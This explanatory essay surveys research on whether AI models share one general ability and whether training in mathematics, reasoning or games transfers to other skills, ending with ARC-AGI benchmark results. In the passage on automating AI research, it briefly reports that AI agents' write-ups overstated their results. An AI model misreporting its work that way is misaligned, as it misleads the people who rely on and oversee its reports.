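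The ADeLe Team, who have developed a rival way to test AI, argue that factor analysis can't show how many abilities models have. If every model reads English perfectly, reading explains none of the differences between them and won't appear as a factor, even if every task depends on it. The same is true of an ability that all models lack. The factors can therefore change with each new generation of models. Different studies of language models have found one, two and three factors.

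They instead define 18 abilities in advance and rate how much of each a question requires. They use a model's past answers to estimate the level of each requirement it can meet, then predict its success on new questions. They tested this on 15 older models, with kinds of task that were not used for the estimates. Given one question that a model got right and one it got wrong, the method identified the one the model got right 73 to 85% of the time. This shows that the estimates are useful, but not that there are exactly 18 abilities.

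### How uneven the levels are

A strong correlation doesn't mean that models are equally good at everything. Even if every model were excellent at mathematics and poor at running projects, their scores on the two could still be strongly correlated.

The *Remote Labor Index* tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. A project counts as a success if the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. By November it was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

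AI's results in mathematics and freelance work aren't directly comparable, so we can't conclude that it is far better at mathematics just because models have solved famous problems but still fail at most of these projects. OpenAI's model fully solved roughly 6% of the about 4,000 open problems it attempted, which is lower than the 41.3% success rate on the freelance projects. The mathematics results are impressive because no person had solved those problems. A professional has already completed every freelance project, so a failure there puts the model below a human standard.

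Inventing new methods also seems to lag behind. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to improve how a model is trained. It compares their results with those of a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen this method, and their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The best agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

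Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents the related problem of training a small language model in as few steps as possible. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the best runs used techniques similar to published ones. The agents differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. This kind of research combines prediction with goal optimisation, so we can't tell from an overall score which of the two held an agent back.

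A high general score doesn't guarantee good everyday work either. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two models scored 65% on average. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reported on six models, including the two that led its index of general capability. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

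### Is there a single scale?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) raise a more basic objection to ranking minds by general intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless goals and environments, and they argue that no way of weighting them is uniquely correct.

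Suppose a person scores 90 on abstract puzzles, 30 on science questions and 80 on running projects, while a model scores 70, 90 and 45. The model has the higher weighted average if science counts double (about 74 to 58), but the person does if projects count double (70 to about 63). Legg and Hutter's universal measure has a similar problem, since its ranking depends on the choice of reference computer.

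Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence *strange* to the extent that it differs from our own. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman abilities alongside surprising mistakes. Haznitrama and colleagues found some evidence of this strangeness. Only two of their ten models tended to do worse on the same versions of the tests as people did. People struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, while models often made mistakes even when they had the full record.

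On this view, a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence. Researchers can alter a photograph in ways that people don't notice but that make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Critics have taken such failures as proof that these programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and that these mistakes might look just as ridiculous to a mind that didn't make them. They also caution that a high IQ score, which may indicate broader abilities in a person, needn't do so in a machine.

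Their argument is strongest when comparing AI with people. It matters less when comparing language models with one another, because their scores on different tests correlate so highly. If twelve tests all correlate at 0.73, the average of any six will correlate with the average of the other six at 0.94, so two people who disagreed completely about which tests mattered would still rank the models in nearly the same order. This would not hold if the comparison included specialised systems such as AlphaGo or the software in a self-driving car.

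One could reply that the gaps keep closing. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If AI eventually surpassed people at every task, it would rank above them under any set of weights.

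Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen while machines are built so differently from people. Progress has been rapid, so we should be cautious about naming any particular task that AI will continue to fail. But the fact that gaps are closing doesn't show that there is one underlying ability, because developers might be closing each gap separately. For now, Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is poor evidence that it can edit a video.

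## Does training an AI system in one kind improve the others?

Researchers can test whether training an AI model in one kind of intelligence improves another by copying the model, training one copy and leaving the other alone. The copies start out identical, the researchers choose which one to train, and taking one test doesn't affect how either copy does on the next. Apart from chance, any difference in their later scores must come from the training. A similar study in people, such as one on whether a course in logic improves forecasting, needs volunteers and another course for the control group, and the two groups may still differ from the start.

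It is hard to tell whether training an AI model in one kind of intelligence improves another, because of what the model learned before the experiment. A model that researchers "train on mathematics" has usually read a huge number of solved problems already. If its science scores rise after the training, it may have learned something new that helps with science, or it may only be using what it already knew.

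### From predicting text to reasoning and planning

Language models are the biggest test of whether training in prediction improves other kinds of intelligence. Being able to do a sum helps a model predict the last line of a worked example. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 only to predict text, added two-digit numbers perfectly after seeing a few examples, and got 80% of three-digit sums right. OpenAI found fewer than 1% of those three-digit sums in the training data, so the model had not just memorised them. But it got only about 10% of five-digit sums right, although the method is the same for numbers of any length.

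Planning improved less. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues gave models problems about stacking blocks in a required order. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to predict text and then to give answers that people rated highly, and it solved about a third of the problems. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words but kept the form of each problem the same, GPT-4 solved almost none. In 2024 OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the reworded ones.

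Training on prediction alone is not enough, partly because it teaches a model to continue a text as its writer probably would, including any mistakes. Reasoning models get extra training that rewards them for reaching the right answer.

### From mathematics to other tasks

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one language model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. The base model had not yet been trained to answer questions, as language models usually are.

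One copy learned by imitation, which meant reproducing a larger model's solutions word by word. The researchers kept only the solutions with the right final answer. Another copy learned by reinforcement, writing its own solutions while a program checked only the final answers. If this copy solves a problem in two of eight attempts, its average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the two successful solutions more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 each, and the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, training on that problem doesn't change the copy.

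| Test | Before training (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

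Much of the large gain in planning scores may have come from the model learning to state its answers clearly, rather than from transfer from symbolic reasoning to goal optimisation. The planning test uses yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so blind guessing should score well above the original model's 10.7%. That model must often have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. Any training that taught it to finish with a clear answer would have raised its score.

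Reinforcement raised the average score on science, programming and medicine from 37% to 46%, while imitation raised it by less than one point and made the model much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues also found that, among more than 20 published reasoning models, gains carried over better in those trained by reinforcement, regardless of size or design.

Reinforcement probably carries over better because it changes the model less. Imitation trains the model to match another model's wording at every step, even where the wording doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Reinforcement takes solutions the model already produces and makes the successful ones more likely. When Huan's team asked for a resignation email, the reinforcement copy ranked its words differently from the original model in 14 places, and the imitation copy did so in 158. Many of the imitation copy's were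 words like "wait" and "alternatively", which are more useful for working through a hard maths problem than for writing an email.

Huan and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity before and after training, and this measure supports this explanation less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, the average change was almost the same after imitation (38.2) as after reinforcement (36.9), though the average score was 21% after imitation and 53% after reinforcement.

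### Teaching a skill or bringing it out

Later work mostly confirms the advantage of reinforcement. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes models that learned to find counterexamples, with a program checking their answers. On a separate test of school mathematics, reinforcement raised the score from 83% to 88%, while the score after imitation alone was 82%. The original model already answered in the right format on this test, so better formatting can't explain the gain.

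It is less clear what the reinforcement teaches. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a smaller Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. The logic problems were about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

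| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training the model on knights and knaves logic puzzles improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little to improve its performance on the puzzles. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a lot of mathematics while learning to predict text, so any reinforcement could bring that knowledge out. It had probably seen few logic puzzles of this sort, so it had to learn how to solve them.

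Some of the science gains may again come from learning the answer format. The model began at about 10% on questions with four options, and the copy trained on mathematics reached only 19.6%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

A 2025 experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues supports the idea that reinforcement can bring out existing ability. They rewarded another Qwen model at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

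Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) found in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* that training an OLMo model only on puzzles whose solutions must satisfy several constraints at once also improved its mathematics. The model initially solved 16% of a set of hard mathematics problems in at least one of 32 attempts. Learning from worked puzzle solutions added about seven points, ordinary reinforcement learning added six more, and their full method reached 36%. They think the model learned general steps, such as calculating something and then checking it, and combined them into longer chains. Imitation evidently helps in some cases, perhaps when the solutions contain useful steps that the model rarely takes by itself. But solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on a single try.

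Results differ on which subjects benefit. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports tests of models trained on mathematics, programming, database queries or general reasoning. The models improved in nine of the twelve combinations of training in one subject and testing in another. Training in mathematics helped the other subjects most, but mathematics was the hardest subject to improve by training in another, whereas in Yang's experiment it was the easiest. This may be because the starting models had different amounts of unused mathematical ability. The studies also used different measures, since the later one calculated a guaranteed minimum for accuracy rather than accuracy itself.

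Training an AI system in one skill can also weaken another. According to the review *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), training on mathematics helps with logic puzzles and vice versa, but training only on programming slightly lowers mathematics scores. In Yang's experiment, a model that had learned science lost 13 points on the science test after the researchers trained it on mathematics. Models trained on mathematics before science lost no points on either subject.

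Most of these experiments stay close to symbolic reasoning. In 2025 Bo Liu and colleagues started from goal optimisation instead. They trained the small Qwen model that Yang later used by having it play Kuhn poker, a simple three-card game, against itself. Its mathematics scores rose by 8.6 points and its general reasoning scores by 8.4. A model already trained in reasoning gained only about two points from playing games. We would expect this if the poker mostly brought out abilities that the first model already had.

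### Reasoning and forecasting

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed Metaculus's spring tournament, in which eight models were each entered in a standard version and a version set to reason for longer. The longer-reasoning version scored higher in all eight pairs. For example, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points per question with longer reasoning and 4.6 without. If each version were equally likely to win, the chance of eight wins out of eight would be (1/2)⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.004. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because all the pairs answered the same questions, and questions that happened to favour longer reasoning would have helped all eight longer-reasoning versions.

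The comparison shows that reasoning for longer improves forecasts. It doesn't show whether training in reasoning does, because both versions of a model have the same *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) and differ only in how long they reason before answering. Developers did have to train the models to make good use of long reasoning. Testing whether that training improves forecasting would require comparing copies of a model from before and after it, with the same news and the same time to reason.

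Training for correct answers can make a model's probabilities less accurate. When GPT-4 had been trained only to predict text, its confidence in its answers to exam questions differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. After further training, the gap was about seven points. A simple reward for right answers doesn't train a model to express its uncertainty accurately, because a wrong answer gets no reward whether the model is 51% or 99% sure of it.

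In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues had a model state its confidence in each answer and subtracted the Brier score from its reward for correctness. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model claims certainty, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 60% confidence, the expected penalty falls to 0.24 and the expected reward is 0.36. Ordinary reinforcement learning damaged calibration, while the new reward improved it without lowering accuracy, even on subjects outside the training.

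Later in 2025, Nikhil Chandak and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on forecasting questions generated automatically from news reports. It then matched much larger models at predicting events from May to August 2025. The training also improved its calibration on standard tests of other subjects, meaning it got better at judging how likely its answers were to be right. This is transfer from one sort of prediction to another, and it doesn't show that forecasting practice improves deduction or planning.

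### From search to intuition

AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go by training its network to imitate the results of its own search. One round of this training works as follows, with invented numbers for the moves.

1. The network looks at a position and immediately gives move A a probability of 40%, B 40% and C 20%.
2. The program searches 1,600 lines of play. It tries A 1,200 times, B 300 times and C 100 times, because A keeps leading to better positions.
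3. The program turns these counts into shares of 75%, 19% and 6%, and uses them to choose its move.
4. It finishes the game against itself and records who won.
5. Training adjusts the network so that, when it sees the position again, its first estimate is closer to 75%, 19% and 6%. Training also brings its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result.
6. The better network guides the next search, which finds still better moves for the network to imitate.

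The program began with random play and repeated this process over millions of games. Eventually the network could recognise at once what the program had earlier needed search to work out. Something similar may happen when a chess player studies a position for an hour and later sees the right move in a similar one immediately. But the network without search never became as strong as the full program.

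The skill is limited to Go because of how DeepMind built the network. Its input is a board of 19 by 19 points, and its output is a probability for playing on each point or passing, so it can't take a chess position as input. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used the same method for Go, chess and shogi, but DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game, so the intuition learned in one didn't carry over to the others.

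Language models can take in any problem that someone can write down, so their intuitions could in principle extend to more kinds of problem. In 2024 Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta trained a language model to immediately give the answers it had previously worked out step by step. This worked for several tasks, such as ignoring a misleading opinion in a question, but not for school mathematics. Some calculations may need more steps than a network can do before it starts to answer.

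SOAR is a system for solving visual puzzles that won a 2025 paper award from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs competitions on them. It searches for a short program that solves each puzzle, then trains its language model on the results. Failed programs are useful too, because a program that gives the wrong output for one puzzle correctly solves a different puzzle with that output. SOAR eventually solved 52% of a set of ARC puzzles. It got better at searching for solutions to new puzzles as well as remembering old ones, but all the puzzles were of the same general type.

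### The argument that progress will not transfer

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) argues that progress in one capacity will not by itself bring progress in others. It lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, including causal reasoning, having a body and taking part in institutions.

1. These requirements belong to different levels of description, such as computation, biology, culture and economics.
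2. Something at a higher level can take many forms at a lower one. Money, for example, can be coins, shells or entries in a bank's computer, so the laws of economics can't be restated as laws of physics. Jerry Fodor made this argument about the sciences in 1974.
3. The requirements therefore can't be reduced to one another.
4. So meeting one requirement does not in itself bring an AI system closer to meeting the rest, and no single advance will produce general intelligence.

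The last step needs more support, because two things can be irreducible to each other and still affect each other. Nobody can define health in terms of income, but a pay rise may still make someone healthier. Whether training in one ability improves another is a question for experiments, and those above show that it sometimes does. Bakshi also cites experiments, including work by Hu and colleagues that found gains from reinforcement often disappear outside the subject of the training. These results suggest that transfer is unreliable, but not that it never happens.

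Bakshi also makes testable predictions, including that progress in connecting symbols to the world won't transfer to causal reasoning. A rank correlation above 0.7 between tests of the two, across at least ten families of models, would count against this. The prediction could easily fail, since Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. However, a high correlation alone would not prove transfer.

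### The ARC puzzles

Bakshi's main example is ARC-AGI, a series of tests based on a 2019 benchmark by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "keep only the largest shape", and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, similar models scored from under 10% to about 20%, and the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. Bakshi concludes that the models had mastered one benchmark without gaining the general skill it was meant to measure.

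The pattern repeated with ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch, although models had largely mastered the first two versions by then.

These falls in score are weaker evidence than they look, because the designers build each version to expose what current AI systems can't do. If a teacher replaced every question the class could answer, marks would fall even if the pupils were learning a great deal. The falls show that high scores on one version don't guarantee high scores on the next. But they can't be used to measure how much skill carried over, because the new puzzles are also harder for AI systems.

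The scores have also recovered, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows. GPT-5.6 had already passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in the month that Bakshi's paper appeared.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
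| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

The perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% on the standard setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories.

GPT-5.6 had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet it did badly at the simple games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score without any further training. The low score was therefore partly due to the model losing track of what it had already worked out, so it isn't clear evidence that symbolic reasoning fails to carry over to goal optimisation.

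GPT-6's play suggests that symbolic reasoning can help with planning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for each game to record object positions, the rules it had discovered and its planned sequence of moves. When it could also run code, it wrote programs to search for a route through a maze and to check its predictions against the results. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In these games, it used symbols to predict the results of its actions and used those predictions to reach its goal.

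This shows the model combining the three abilities, but not how it acquired them. They might have developed through training in mathematics and programming, or OpenAI might have trained the model on many similar games. There is some reason to suspect targeted training, since anyone can play 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games and developers could make many more like them. ARC Prize's puzzles also represent colours as numbers, and in 2025 its researchers noticed a model using the right colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which colour each number stood for. It had probably seen ARC puzzles in training.

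The uneven scores in the table also suggest that skill doesn't transfer automatically. DeepSeek's model and Inkling 2 Small do well on the grid puzzles in the first two versions but very badly on the games in the third. If skill at the puzzles were enough for the games, both models should have done much better on the third version. An adapted setup might help them, but GPT-6 scored 62.7% even with the standard one.

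However, a system can do well on games it wasn't trained on. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an openly available language model. The system tests guesses about a game's rules, records which ones it has confirmed or ruled out, and saves useful pieces of code. It scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without any training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many separate improvements in the system. Some of its entries also used extra reinforcement learning, so the original model's general ability can't fully explain the results.

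A high score doesn't necessarily require general ability. Faisal reports that a tiny model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize listed 37.6% as the best score by a commercial model in late 2025, although the two models may have been tested on different sets of puzzles.

ARC Prize sees GPT-6's results as progress towards generalisation but does not call the model generally intelligent, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he is impressed that GPT-6 builds symbolic models of the games, but that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is. A developer could separate transfer from targeted training by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one practises on puzzle games, and then testing both on ARC-AGI-3. Outsiders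 can't do this for the leading models because they don't have the weights or the training data.
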